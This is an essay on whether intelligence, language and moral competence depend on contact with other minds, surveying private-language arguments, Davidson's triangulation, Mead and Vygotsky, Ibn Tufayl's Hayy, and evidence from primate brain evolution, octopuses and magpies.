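# Whether a mind can stay competent without other minds: empathy, social contact and intelligence

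## What the question is and what counts as isolation

Humans grow up, learn to speak, and mostly live and work among other people. Philosophers and psychologists have long disagreed about what that company does for the mind. Some hold that high-order intelligence and moral behaviour depend on it, and on empathy, the capacity to grasp or share what others feel. Others hold that humans need company only because of how they are built, as they need sleep, and that a differently built mind might manage without it. AI researchers have joined the dispute. François Chollet, for example, claims that intelligence is situational, inseparable from the surroundings in which it works. The dispute affects what these researchers can expect of a virtual mind, one that runs as software without a biological body and could in principle run with no other mind near it.

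The word "alone" can cover very different degrees of isolation. When the website Edge (2018) collected questions from scientists, Bruce Hood, a developmental psychologist at the University of Bristol, asked what the mind of a child would be like if the child grew up in total isolation from other animals. This condition excludes parents, playmates and even pets. An infant could not survive it without a machine to feed and warm it, and the children in the nearest real cases, such as Victor of Aveyron and Genie, were less isolated.

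The other case is the mathematician Andrew Wiles. *How Math's Most Famous Proof Nearly Broke* (Nautilus, 2015) recounts that he worked on Fermat's Last Theorem alone and in secret in his attic for seven years. The theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2, and nobody had proved it in some 350 years. Wiles worried that news of the attempt would draw too much attention. He told only his wife, according to a biography from the Abel Prize (2016).

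Wiles's solitude was real but narrow. He stopped discussing one topic with his colleagues. According to the account he wrote for the Shaw Prize in 2005, he found Fermat's Last Theorem in a library book at the age of ten, trained under John Coates at Cambridge, and collaborated with Barry Mazur at Harvard. He returned to the problem in 1986 because new ideas from Frey, Serre and Ribet suggested a way to prove it, and he spent the next seven years searching earlier work for clues. By 1993 he also had two small daughters, and he wrote that he could not imagine the period without his family. The child in Hood's question has no books, teachers, collaborators, earlier work or family.

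### Three kinds of isolation, and company without empathy

The child and the mathematician differ partly in when their isolation began. Developmental isolation means growing up without normal contact with others, while adult isolation means losing contact after developing normally. Unlike a two-year-old, a forty-year-old castaway arrives with speech, habits and a memory of how other people argue and object.

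The older castaway also brings a good deal of culture ashore. Cultural isolation is having no access to the language, records and techniques that others have produced. It is easy to confuse with developmental isolation because the two usually occur together. In *The Gap is Social*, the psychologists Tomasello and Moll (2010) imagine a child alone on a desert island and expect that the child's cognition would not differ much from an ape's. They reason that humans inherit the practices, tools and institutions of earlier generations as well as genes, and that the island child would be adapted to absorb this culture but have no access to it. Tomasello had already used the island example in a 1999 book, and Duke Magazine's *What Makes Us Human* reports him giving a rather different reason: the special human capacities are inborn, but they develop only through social interaction because they need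 exercise.

On the cultural explanation, a library would help the child, supposing the child could somehow learn to read, but it would do little if the child lacks practice with a partner. Tomasello and Moll add that a child raised by chimpanzees would fare no better than the child on the island. This doesn't quite decide between the two explanations. The child would have plenty of company, which seems to favour the cultural one, but on their own account chimpanzees do not form joint goals with a partner, so the child would lack that practice too.

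Isolation also varies in degree. An adult may keep a project secret, spend a winter at a remote station, or be held in solitary confinement. Even with dozens of other people in the building, a child in an institution may suffer psychosocial deprivation, which is a lack of responsive care and stimulation rather than of food or medical care.

A further condition, company without empathy, involves no isolation. The mind has people around it throughout its life but does not feel with them, or does not care what happens to them. This condition needs separate treatment because "minds need other minds" and "minds need empathy" are separate claims. A person might break down in solitude yet manage in company with very little empathy, and a compassionate hermit is conceivable. Ted Chiang's story "The Lifecycle of Software Objects" contains a similar contrast. In the journalist John Last's retelling,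 in *What Feral Children Can Teach Us About AI*, digital minds that live in isolation without language turn feral and obsessive, while those taught by software turn psychopathic. The story is fiction and proves nothing about real minds, but Chiang was right to imagine two different ways of going wrong.

### What "competent" may mean

The claim that a solitary mind would be incompetent is also ambiguous. In the plainest sense, competence is the ability to solve problems, such as proving a theorem, finding food or repairing an engine.

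Moral competence is a separate matter, and it includes acting as well as judging. *Why Does Empathy Matter for Morality?* (2019), a reply to a sceptic about empathy, argues that moral competence is not limited to moral judgement. Most people wouldn't call someone morally competent who can explain exactly why fraud is wrong but commits it anyway. Moral competence is harder to assess in an isolated mind, because a castaway's clean record is weak evidence when there was nobody to cheat. The informative test is how such a mind would treat other people on meeting them.

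Competence may also mean reliability, where an agent's judgement and conduct stay sound over time, including when nobody corrects it. Philosophical work on autonomy, or self-government, suggests what this might involve. Baumann (2008), in *Reconsidering Relational Autonomy*, describes John Christman's view that a person is competent only if her beliefs and motives contain no manifest contradictions, she does not gravely deceive herself, and she can carry out her intentions when nothing external stops her. Christman also requires robustness, meaning that her reflection on her own motives gives the same result across a variety of circumstances. An agent that meets all of these demands in its first week alone might meet none of them by its third year.

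Wiles's work illustrates how someone can be good at solving problems without always being reliable. In June 1993 he announced a complete proof, but one step did not hold. Nick Katz, one of the journal's six reviewers, found the error after spending two months checking his share of the 200-page manuscript with a colleague, Luc Illusie. Wiles took until September 1994 to repair it, with help from Katz and then from his former student Richard Taylor, though he had the decisive idea himself. Groups of mathematicians publish mistakes too, so nobody can say that solitude caused this one, but Wiles believed the argument was sound until someone else read it.

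### Reading a feeling, sharing it, caring about it

"Empathy", like "competence", has several senses. Suppose a con artist sells a worthless investment to a widower. He notices that the widower is lonely, guesses that he would like to leave something to his grandchildren, hears the hesitation in his voice and knows when to stop talking. The con artist is very good at cognitive empathy, which psychologists also call theory of mind. This is working out what another person believes, wants or feels, whether or not one shares the feeling. He does not share the widower's loneliness, so he lacks affective empathy, which is feeling something like what another person feels because they feel it. He also does not care what happens to the widower afterwards, so he lacks empathic concern, which is caring about another person's welfare and having a motive to help.

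Now the widower's daughter telephones. Her father is delighted with his investment, and she shares none of the delight; she is frightened for him and wants to stop the payment. She has empathic concern without affective empathy in the sense just given. (Martin Hoffman, a psychologist with a broader definition, would count her fear as empathy, because it fits her father's situation better than it fits her own.)

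In *Against Empathy*, the psychologist Paul Bloom (2016) generalizes the con artist's case. He argues that cognitive empathy is a form of intelligence and as amoral as any other. It helps people who want to improve the world, but successful con men, seducers and torturers have it too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empathy* describes the link between sharing a person's feeling and caring about that person as contingent. Someone may become concerned just by recognizing, with detachment, that another person is in need. And someone who shares another's suffering too intensely may end up feeling only personal distress, which is a wish for their own bad feeling to stop.

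Affective empathy also differs from emotional contagion, in which a person catches a mood without knowing where it came from. Malbois and Hurst-Majno (2022), in *Empathy is not so perfect!*, give the example of a patient who grows nervous in a waiting room full of nervous patients and thinks the feeling is his own. They would call it affective empathy if he realised that the feeling belonged to the other patients.

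Researchers define empathy in different ways. *Therapeutic modulation of empathy*, a 2026 review, treats affective and cognitive empathy as components that interact but that injury or treatment can alter separately. Another 2026 review, *The Dual Facets of Emotion Perception in Adult Attachment Representations*, also separates the two, but it groups empathic concern with affective empathy. Malbois and Hurst-Majno cite a survey of research on empathy in medical education in which 85% of the studies defined empathy as having a cognitive component, 37% included a feeling process, and 20% gave no definition. Only 13% used a measure that matched their own definition well. So a report that a group "lacks empathy" can mean several things, depending on what the researchers measured.

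### Constitutive and causal dependence

If human intelligence depends on other people, the kind of dependence determines whether this has any implications for nonhuman minds.

X depends on Y causally if Y in fact produces or sustains X, though something else might do so too. For example, most people get vitamin D from sunlight, but a tablet can also supply it. X depends on Y constitutively if having Y is part of what it is to have X, so that X without Y is impossible, or □(X → Y). Nobody can be an aunt without a niece or nephew. A causal claim is about how X comes about in the creatures we know, and it leaves open whether another kind of creature could get X some other way. Only constitutive dependence would therefore settle the question for every possible mind.

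The debate that Baumann reviews, between Christman and the philosopher Marina Oshana, has this structure. Christman grants that upbringing and relationships affect a person's autonomy, but treats them as background conditions and defines autonomy only by her capacities and psychological states. Oshana's definition also includes the person's social position, which must let her actually manage the key parts of her life despite others who might coerce her. A solitary mind with all the right inner capacities could therefore be autonomous on Christman's account, but it is hard to see how it could be on Oshana's, since it has no social position.

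Philosophers have applied the distinction to social understanding. De Jaegher, Di Paolo and Gallagher (2010), in *Can social interaction constitute social cognition?*, distinguish three roles that interaction might play in understanding others: it may be part of the context, enable the understanding, or partly constitute it. They argue that interaction can sometimes even replace mechanisms inside the individual. Herschbach, in *On the role of social interaction in social cognition*, objects that this classification does not separate the roles clearly. Baumann similarly worries that the distinction between causal and constitutive fits a single moment better than a whole life, in which relationships form a person who then changes those relationships. These are fair objections to how neatly the scheme divides the roles, but they don't settle whether anything else could serve the same function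 as company.

The same distinction applies to empathy and morality. In *Against Empathy* (which shares its title with Bloom's talk), the philosopher Jesse Prinz (2011) denies both that empathy is a component of moral judgement and that it is a necessary cause of it. One could accept either denial without the other. Passos-Ferreira's reply to Prinz, *In defense of empathy*, lists five kinds of necessity that people have had in mind: constitutional, epistemological, developmental, motivational and normative. If empathy were necessary only for moral development, for instance, children might need it even if a mind that never had a childhood did not.

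No number of observations of lonely or neglected humans can establish constitutive dependence, because they cannot rule out a substitute for company. One competent mind that had never had company would refute it, provided everyone agreed that the mind was competent. But if "moral agent" means a member of a moral community, a hermit is not one by definition, and that tells us nothing about whether the hermit would keep a promise.

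Causal findings are still worth having because an emulated mind, a virtual mind copied from the workings of a particular human brain, might well keep the needs of the original. An ability can depend causally on company in two ways, with different consequences. It may need company to form, or it may need company to last. Wiles had all the company he needed to form his abilities, so his seven years in the attic are evidence only about whether abilities need company to last.

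### Which isolation each kind of evidence tests

Few studies involve only one of these conditions. The right-hand column lists what the subject still has, because that often matters as much as what is missing.

| Kind of evidence | Condition it tests | What the subject still has |
|---|---|---|
| Animals that grow up or live apart from their kind | Developmental isolation, sometimes adult isolation | Food, shelter, inborn behaviour |
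| Children who grow up shut away | Developmental and cultural isolation together | Very little, often with abuse besides |
| Deaf children without a language they can perceive | Cultural isolation, in large part | Family and daily company |
| Orphanage studies | Psychosocial deprivation, a partial developmental isolation | Food, other children, some speech |
| Adults cut off from others | Adult isolation | Language, memory, training |
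| Groups and individuals on the same reasoning task | Brief solitude only | Everything except discussion |
| People with impaired empathy or emotion | Company without empathy | Company and culture |
| Artificial systems that learn from human text | No company during development, but no cultural isolation | Language and records |

Nobody has brought up a child with full access to human records and no human company, so the human cases cannot fully separate the effects of lacking books from the effects of lacking people. Artificial systems come closest to having the records without the company. Last presents language models as having language without a mind, the reverse of Victor, who had a mind without language, but whether the models lack a mind is disputed.

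## Philosophical arguments that thought requires other minds

Several philosophers have argued that a relation to other minds is part of what thought or language is. If they are right, no study of castaways or neglected children could find a thinking mind that had never met another. The best-known argument of this kind comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), although it is doubtful that Wittgenstein himself drew the conclusion others have drawn from it.

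### Wittgenstein's diary and the lifelong Crusoe

Wittgenstein asks whether there could be a private language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Private Language* explains that the words of such a language would refer to sensations that only the speaker can know, so nobody else could understand it. A diary in a secret code does not count, because someone could break the code. Wittgenstein's example is a person who wants to record each time a certain sensation returns.

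1. The diarist has the sensation, attends to it, writes "S", and resolves to write "S" whenever the same sensation returns.
2. This gives "S" a meaning only if it settles which later uses of "S" would be correct.
3. The diarist cannot define "S" in other words, and the sensation has no outward expression. The only guide to later use is the diarist's own impression that the sensation is the same.
4. So whatever seems correct to the diarist is correct.
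5. Where nothing can seem correct and still be wrong, it makes no sense to speak of being correct. "S" is a mark without a meaning.

Wittgenstein makes the same point about rules in general. Thinking that one is obeying a rule is different from obeying it, so nobody can obey a rule "privately".

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that remembering what "S" stood for may not help the diarist, because a memory, accurate or not, has to be of something definite, and it is unclear whether the diarist ever fixed anything definite to remember. This objection does not rest on the fallibility of memory, which affects public words too. Wittgenstein compares the appeal to memory to buying several copies of the same morning paper to make sure that its reports are true.

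He then supposes that whenever the diarist writes "S", a manometer shows a rise in blood pressure. Now "S" has a use, and the diarist can be wrong about it. But "S" is no longer private, since anyone could learn that it means something like "blood pressure rising".

In this example, an instrument gives "S" a meaning without any help from a second person. The argument requires a standard independent of the speaker's impressions, and a person alone in a physical world has many of those. According to the encyclopedia, the argument therefore does not rule out a lifelong Crusoe, a human being isolated from birth who devises a language for his own purposes. Wittgenstein introduces the topic by imagining people who speak only in monologue, and whose language an explorer might learn to translate.

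Even the narrower conclusion about the diarist is disputed. Law (2025), in *A Short Introduction to Wittgenstein's Private Language Argument*, sets out three interpretations of the argument and thinks none succeeds.

In 1954, A. J. Ayer and Rush Rhees, a friend and former student of Wittgenstein's, debated whether a lifelong Crusoe, alone since infancy, could invent a language. Munz (2024), in *Discussions of a Private Language*, reconstructs the exchange, partly from Rhees's unpublished letters. Ayer imagined an infant nursed by a wolf on a desert island who grows up able to recognise many things there. Ayer saw no contradiction in his inventing names for them, and no reason why he could name the birds but not his own sensations.

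Rhees replied that Crusoe's names would not be names. Crusoe might use a mark regularly, for instance to show where he has hidden something, but if he suddenly used it differently, nobody could say he had used it wrongly. Suppose he calls an edible bird "ba", mistakes an inedible bird for it, says "ba" and kills it. Rhees granted that this is a mistake, but one of a kind that animals make, and Crusoe could have made it without words. Rhees also compared Crusoe's marks to a wallpaper pattern that happens to translate into a mathematical proof. Other people could use the pattern as a proof, but its designer was not proving anything. Rhees's exact condition, given in a letter to the philosopher John Wisdom, was that a man need not speak a language with others, but others must speak it and he must have learned it.

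Rhees seems right about the bird, but he picked an easy case. Suppose that Crusoe paints one sign over buried eggs and another over dried fish, then digs under the egg sign and finds fish. The fish feeds him just as well, but he has used the wrong sign, and he discovered this by digging. Rhees could answer that nothing settles whether Crusoe made a slip or changed his rule. That may be true with two signs, but if Crusoe had fifty that he combined and consulted every winter, a slip would usually be a much better explanation.

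Even if Rhees were right, he would have shown only that language requires other minds. Extending his conclusion to thought requires the assumption, stated in the encyclopedia article *Private Language Problem*, that nobody can have true or false thoughts and draw inferences from them without a language to think in. Anyone who thinks apes or infants have beliefs will reject this assumption.

According to Hacker's *Robinson Crusoe Sails Again* (2010), philosophers lost interest in Crusoe over the following decade, as they realised that Wittgenstein's target had been sensation words cut off from any behavioural expression. Saul Kripke revived the question in 1982.

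### Kripke's community of adders

In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language*, Kripke presents an argument that he found in Wittgenstein but did not quite attribute to him. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* explains his example, which is about addition.

1. Everyone has added only finitely many pairs of numbers. Suppose that someone has never added a number as large as 57.
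2. Define another function, "quus", written ⊕. If x and y are both less than 57, x ⊕ y = x + y. Otherwise x ⊕ y = 5.
3. All of this person's past answers fit both functions. If she meant plus by "+", she should now answer 125 to "68 + 57". If she meant quus, she should answer 5.
4. Nothing in her past behaviour or her mind settles which she meant. She may have been disposed to answer 125, but people are also disposed to make errors, so a disposition shows only what she would say and not what she ought to say.
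5. Considered by herself, then, she can only answer as it strikes her, and again there is no difference between seeming right and being right.
6. In practice people do say that someone means plus, and they say it when her answers agree often enough with their own. The difference between right and wrong comes from this agreement.

Kripke calls this a sceptical solution because it starts from the sceptic's conclusion that no fact about the person makes it true that she means plus. It only gives the conditions under which a community may say that she does.

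The argument excludes less than it appears to. Kripke distinguishes a person who is physically isolated from a person "considered in isolation", and *Kripke's Wittgenstein and the Impossibility of Private Language* (Humphrey, 1996) argues that, on his account, only a person considered in isolation cannot follow rules. Critics have often missed this, partly because of how Kripke wrote. Kripke says that anyone who describes Crusoe as following a rule is taking him into the community and applying its criteria to him. This could apply even to a man who has been alone since birth. *Community Rules* (Kloeg, 2013) accepts that meaning depends on a community but concludes that a lifelong Crusoe can follow rules, because he belongs to the human community.

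Blackburn (1984) thinks even this gives the community too large a role. People use their own criteria whenever they describe anything, including a tree on an uninhabited island, but nobody infers that the tree depends on them. Blackburn borrows Michael Dummett's example of a Crusoe who finds a Rubik's cube on the beach and works out how to solve it. This Crusoe has a technique, and he will soon learn from the cube that a move can seem right and be wrong.

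A community may also be unable to supply what Kripke says the individual lacks. All the people who have ever lived have together added only finitely many numbers, so their answers also fit some version of quus. Kripke's defenders can reply that the community needs no further judge, because justification stops at its agreement. But they must then explain why justification cannot stop with one careful person. Wright (1984) doubts that the sceptical solution is coherent.

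Kripke wanted to show that no language could be solitary. Paul Boghossian objects, as Kloeg reports, that Kripke's description of how people actually attribute meanings could show at most that our own language is not solitary.

### Davidson's triangle

Donald Davidson held that a creature that has always been alone cannot have thoughts. He argued from what he called triangulation, in which two creatures respond to the same thing in the world and to each other's responses. In *Triangulation, Objectivity and the Ambiguity Problem*, Montminy (2003) distinguishes two arguments in Davidson's reasoning, one of which is about what fixes the object of a thought. He applies both to an imagined Robinson Crusoe who has always been alone and who says "banana" when he sees one.

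1. What Robinson's word or thought is about depends on what normally causes it.
2. The cause is a chain. It includes the banana, the light that the banana reflects and the pattern of light at Robinson's eyes.
3. Nothing in Robinson's responses, however complex they are, singles out one link of this chain.
4. If Friday also responds to the banana, and the two men respond to each other's responses, the banana is the one cause that they share.
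5. So only triangulation can make Robinson's thought a thought about a banana, and without it he has no thoughts about anything.

The other argument is about error.

1. Nobody can have a belief without understanding that it might be false, which requires the concept of objective truth.
2. A creature can acquire this concept only by comparing its responses with someone else's, and the comparison requires language.
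3. So a creature that has never communicated has no beliefs. Since Davidson thought that all other attitudes depend on belief, it has no desires or intentions either.

If the argument about objects works, it is unclear why Robinson must actually have met someone. Montminy compares two occasions on which Robinson says "banana" in identical situations, one shortly before he first meets Friday and one afterwards. Davidson does not suppose that meeting Friday teaches Robinson to attend to fruit instead of light, so the two occasions differ only in Robinson's history. Davidson did think that history matters to thought. He denied that Swampman, an exact replica of himself that a lightning bolt creates by chance, has thoughts, because the replica has no past dealings with the world. But Robinson has years of dealings with bananas. Montminy concludes that Robinson needs at most the ability to triangulate,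 which a lifelong castaway might well have.

Nature might also settle what Robinson is thinking about without Friday. As Robinson walks towards a banana, its image on his retina grows, but the banana does not seem to him to grow. This suggests that his visual system already tracks the fruit rather than the light. Montminy doesn't accept this, because one can still say that Robinson responds to any member of a large class of light patterns. However, the same ambiguity remains after Friday arrives. One can reinterpret each man's word "banana" as meaning "stimulation that comes from a banana", and "the cause we share" in a similar way, without making any of their true sentences false. The ambiguity therefore prevents Robinson from thinking only if it prevents everyone from thinking. Ludwig, in *Triangulating on Thought and Norms*, also asks whether a second individual could help if a solitary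 one had no thoughts to begin with.

The argument about error has a weak first premise. Young children and many animals seem to have beliefs without any concept of belief. Perhaps a believer only has to adjust its beliefs when the evidence changes. Davidson replied that a believer must be capable of surprise, and that surprise means noticing that an earlier belief was false. But a dog can be startled by an empty food bowl without reflecting on its beliefs.

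The second premise is doubtful too, because Robinson's own past can be the second point of view. A stick half under water looks bent to him, but later, from another angle, it looks straight. Another day he throws a stone into the pond, expecting it to sink, and it bounces off ice. Montminy thinks that such experiences could teach him that things are not always as he takes them to be. A follower of Davidson might say that Robinson could just as well conclude that the stick had changed. But if he runs his hand along the stick while he looks at it, it feels straight at the same moment as it looks bent. This seems very much like the disagreement that Davidson thought required a second person.

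### Conversation turned inward

The American philosopher George Herbert Mead and the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky both argued that the private mind begins as interaction between people. In lectures that his students published after his death as *Mind, Self, and Society* (1934), Mead described how a self forms.

1. Animals already affect each other by gesture. One dog bares its teeth, and the other shifts its stance in response.
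2. A spoken word is a special gesture because the speaker hears it too, and so can respond to it as the listener would.
3. A child plays at being a parent or a shopkeeper. Later, in organised games, the child has to keep the roles of all the players in mind, and finally learns to take the attitude of the community at large, which Mead calls the generalized other.
4. By taking these attitudes towards its own conduct, the child becomes an object to itself. Having a self consists in this, and thinking is the same conversation carried on inside.

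Mead wrote that one cannot conceive of a self arising outside social experience. This sounds like a claim of constitutive dependence, but his account describes one way a self can arise without showing that it is the only way. He also wrote that one can conceive of a self as absolutely solitary once it has arisen, because it can then provide its own company.

Vygotsky's *Thought and Language* (1934) gives a similar account of inner speech.

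1. Adults direct a young child's attention and actions with words.
2. The child begins to direct its own actions by talking aloud.
3. This talk becomes shorter and harder for others to follow, and eventually goes silent.

In general, Vygotsky held, every higher mental function appears first between people and then within the child.

He supported this with experiments. When he and his colleagues made a task harder, for example by leaving out a pencil that a child needed for drawing, the children talked to themselves almost twice as much, which suggests that the talk helped them think. When they placed children among others who were deaf or spoke a foreign language, the talk stopped altogether in most cases, as one would expect if talking to oneself grows out of talking to others and has not yet fully separated from it.

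These findings describe how human children come to think in words, so they concern causal dependence. Vygotsky himself held that some thinking starts in other ways. He argued that thought and speech have separate roots, and he cited Wolfgang Köhler's chimpanzees, which used tools to solve problems without speech.

Dix (2017), in *I in an other's eye*, extends the developmental account to evolution. Dix argues that modelling other minds came before knowledge of oneself, which reverses the usual view that people understand others by imagining themselves in their place. An animal has to model what others think of it to predict what they will do, and on this account consciousness of self is an accidental by-product. Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber likewise argue that reasoning evolved for use with other people. Dix suggests that designers of artificial agents may do better to build models of other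 minds before models of the self. Recommending this order as more promising would make little sense if the other order were impossible.

### Experiencing oneself as one among others

In "Empathy and Consciousness" (2001), the philosopher Evan Thompson argues that empathy is central to consciousness. He draws on phenomenology, the study of experience as it appears to the person who has it, and particularly on Edmund Husserl and Edith Stein. In this tradition, empathy is the basic experience of another body as a living subject with its own point of view. It is closest to cognitive empathy, but it is more like perception than inference, and it need not involve sharing a feeling or caring about anyone.

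1. I experience my own body as the "here" from which everything else is near or far.
2. When I meet another person, I experience that body as a "here" too.
3. I can then grasp that from over there I am the other one, a body that someone else sees.
4. Only in this way do I come to experience myself as one subject among others, in a world that is there for all of us.
5. Human consciousness of self is therefore intersubjective from the start.

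Step 4 is plausible, but partly because it is close to a definition. Nobody can think of herself as one among others without some idea of others. It is less clear whether she must have met any. Phenomenologists point out that a person who looks at the front of a jar experiences it as having a back, which someone standing elsewhere could see. Husserl's interpreter Dan Zahavi calls this open intersubjectivity, and it requires only possible observers. Zahavi also argues that a simpler self-awareness comes before this, because a pain is mine from the first moment, whether or not anyone else exists.

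So a mind that had always been alone might have experiences, and know them as its own, but have only a limited idea of itself as someone others could see. This could affect its moral abilities more than practical skills such as carpentry. Thompson's account of empathy includes the moral perception of another as a person, and a mind with no practice at this might be slow to recognise a person when it met one.

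### Hayy ibn Yaqzan

Ibn Tufayl, a philosopher and court physician in twelfth-century Muslim Spain, imagined a very competent solitary mind. His hero, Hayy ibn Yaqzan, grows up on an island without people. In one version he arrives as a baby in a box, and in another he forms out of clay, without parents. A doe suckles him. She dies when he is seven, and he cuts open her chest, looking for the obstruction he thinks has stopped her. He finds an empty chamber in the heart and decides that whatever moved her has left. Later he opens the heart of a living animal to see what that chamber holds during life.

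He burns his hand on his first fire and learns to pick up a branch by the unlit end. By his mid-thirties, without a language, he has reasoned from the plants, the animals and the stars to a single necessary cause of everything. He also develops a kind of ethics, watering dry plants and freeing animals from thorns and snares, largely to imitate the heavenly bodies, which give light and warmth to what lies below.

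The story can count against a claim of impossibility only if it is coherent, and Davidson would deny that it is. Ibn Tufayl simply tells the reader that Hayy thinks. But at each stage Hayy expects something, looks, and sometimes turns out to be wrong, and Davidson would have to explain what a companion would add to turn these episodes into thoughts, which is hard to do. Hayy does have some company, since the doe answers his cries for seven years, but she could not give him the linguistic comparison that Davidson's argument about error requires. The story is useless as a prediction about real children, for whom Tomasello and Moll's island child is a much likelier outcome.

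Ibn Tufayl's hero, Hayy, is not good at everything. When Hayy is about fifty, a hermit named Absal lands on the island and teaches him to speak by pointing at things and naming them. Hayy learns of an inhabited island nearby, pities its people and goes to teach them what he has discovered. He assumes they will accept the truth once they hear it, but they grow irritated and turn away, and he goes home with Absal.

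### Which solitary minds the arguments exclude

Davidson's arguments have the most serious implications for a mind that was never social. They imply that it would have no thoughts, but only if a thinker must actually have triangulated, and his critics have good reasons to say that the ability to triangulate would be enough. On Rhees's view, such a mind would have no language, which would rule out thought only if thought requires language. Mead would deny it a self, based on his account of how human selves form.

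Wittgenstein's diary argument does not rule out thought in a mind that has never had company or in one that has lost it, since both live in a world that can correct them. Vygotsky's and Thompson's accounts don't rule it out either, although a mind that had never been social might lack speech or a full sense of being one subject among others.

None of these philosophers set out to deny thought to a mind that was once social. Davidson accepted that the shipwrecked Crusoe of Defoe's novel has thoughts, and Mead allowed for a solitary self. Kripke's argument would deny thought to such a mind on one strict reading, in which meaning requires actual agreement with a community that still exists. The last human alive would then stop meaning anything by her words when her last neighbour died, which is very hard to believe.

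Pears raised a more modest worry about the shipwrecked Crusoe in *Man as the Measure*, a review of Kripke's book. If Crusoe talked to himself for years, his use of some words might have shifted without his noticing. These arguments don't show that this must happen, and whether it does depends on how stable human habits are without correction.

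## Evidence from other animals

The philosophical arguments don't settle whether a mind without company would think badly in practice. Researchers may not isolate human infants to find out, but they have isolated young monkeys, mice and calves. Biologists have also compared species that live in groups with species that live alone. The isolation experiments are closer to the question about isolated minds because they test what an individual animal needs as it grows, whereas the species comparisons are evidence about why intelligence evolved.

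### Humphrey's proposal

The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey (1976), in *The social function of intellect*, proposed that primates evolved high intelligence mainly to deal with each other. By high intelligence he meant the ability to infer what will happen from a combination of events that is new to the animal. Apes in laboratories can do this, but Humphrey had never heard of a wild chimpanzee using its full powers of inference on a practical problem. Chimpanzees fish for termites with probes, but they learn how by trial and error or by copying older animals. The gorillas he watched for two months in the Virunga mountains did little except eat, sleep and play.

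Humphrey concluded that the hard problems came from companions. A young ape needs a group in which to learn its way of life, but the group also contains rivals for food and mates. Each animal has to anticipate how the others will respond to its actions, and they adjust as it does. If the animals that outwit their neighbours leave more offspring, each generation faces cleverer neighbours and needs more intelligence to compete with them.

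An ape on its own would not necessarily be stupid. Humphrey even thought that social habits of mind cause mistakes about things that are not social. For example, a gambler who keeps betting on red because it keeps losing acts as if the roulette wheel will eventually respond to persistence. Humphrey also wanted a laboratory test of social skill, and suggested that the animal's partner could be a machine programmed to react to it. If a machine can fill that role, then problems that change as the animal tries to solve them are what exercise its intellect, and other animals are just the usual source of such problems.

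### Group size, diet and brain size

Humphrey's hypothesis predicts that species with more complex societies will be more intelligent. He had no good measure of either, and he named wolves and orangutans as possible exceptions. In the 1990s Robin Dunbar, an evolutionary psychologist, used two quantities that are easier to measure. One is the average size of a species' groups, N. The other is its neocortex ratio, C, the volume of the neocortex (the brain's folded outer layer) divided by the volume of the rest of the brain. Across primates the two rise together, and Dunbar's best-known fitted line is

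log₁₀ N = 0.093 + 3.389 log₁₀ C.

A species with twice the neocortex ratio of another would therefore live in groups about ten times as large. The explanation that social demands drove the growth of primate brains became known as the social brain hypothesis.

DeCasien, Williams and Higham (2017), in *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality*, repeated the comparison with many more primates and a newer family tree. After allowing for body size and shared ancestry, they found that diet predicted brain size but several measures of sociality did not. Fruit-eaters had larger brains than leaf-eaters. DeCasien's explanation was that fruit is scattered in space and time, and an animal often has to get it out of a tough skin or an awkward place.

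Later work has not settled whether sociality or diet better explains brain size, partly because researchers measure the brain differently. Shultz and Dunbar (2022), in *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates*, combined 44 published analyses. Sociality was consistently associated with absolute brain volume and neocortex size, while diet was associated with brain size relative to the body. Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues (2022) gave their conclusion in their title, *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution*. *Why big brains?* (2021) reports that all the best-fitting models for primates included diet, with some support for sociality, whereas the evidence in carnivores favoured ecology. A 2026 reanalysis, *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited*, finds that primates tended to evolve larger bodies first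 and larger brains later. In monkeys and apes, the brain then grew beyond what body size would predict, which the paper attributes to the demands of social thinking.

Even if the social brain hypothesis is right, it does not show that an individual needs company. Each point on Dunbar's graph is an average for a species or a larger group of related species. Social competition over many generations could have produced abilities that now develop in any healthy infant, with or without company. Polar bears evolved thick fur because the Arctic is cold, but a polar bear born in a warm zoo grows thick fur too. The graph would look the same if every infant's brain instead needed companions to develop.

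The correlation may also arise because the brain limits how many companions an animal can keep track of, and so limits the size of its group. In Shultz and Dunbar's own causal analysis, the neocortex predicts group size, which fits this explanation. The result from DeCasien's team also comes from comparing species, and they warned that it does not link fruit-eating with brain size within a species. It therefore gives no reason to expect a monkey that eats more fruit to have a larger brain than others of its species.

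### Solitary animals

A clever species that lives alone shows that intelligence can evolve and work without much company, which makes it more informative than another correlation. According to *Multiple Determinants of Whole and Regional Brain Volume among Terrestrial Carnivorans* (2012), bears and the weasel family are largely asocial but have relatively large brains. The study found that sociality in carnivores was linked to the relative size of the cerebrum but not to overall brain size. But bears are poor examples of minds that grew up alone, because cubs stay with their mothers for a long time, as do young orangutans.

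The octopus is a much better example. In most species the mother dies at about the time her eggs hatch, nobody looks after the young, and the adults live mostly alone and sometimes eat each other. Yet octopuses learn to tell shapes apart, find their way through mazes and open jars to reach a crab. Some carry halves of coconut shells across the sea floor to hide in later. These abilities must come from inheritance and the octopus's own experience. It is the nearest real counterpart of Hayy ibn Yaqzan, except that Hayy was raised by a doe.

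Octopuses are solitary, yet they learn and solve problems, so these abilities do not always require other minds. They are weaker evidence about high-order intelligence, because opening a jar is much simpler than proving a theorem. Most octopuses also live for only a year or two, which leaves them little time to accumulate knowledge, and they do not live alongside offspring who could learn from them.

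### Magpies in large and small groups

Comparing members of one species gives more direct evidence about individuals. Ashton and colleagues (2018), in *An intraspecific appraisal of the social intelligence hypothesis*, describe tests on wild Australian magpies near Perth, in 14 groups of three to twelve birds. Smulders (2018), in *Smarter through group living?*, gives the number of birds as 56. Each bird had to reach round a barrier, learn which lid colour meant a reward, relearn this after the colours switched, and remember which of ten wells was correct. Birds that did well on one test tended to do well on the others, and birds from larger groups did better overall. Food intake, body size, fear of new objects and time spent on the task did not explain the difference.

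Smulders asks whether the four tests share a cognitive factor or a motivational one. A bird that wanted the food more might need fewer trials on every test. The controls for food intake and time on the task make this explanation less likely, but they don't measure how much a bird wants the food.

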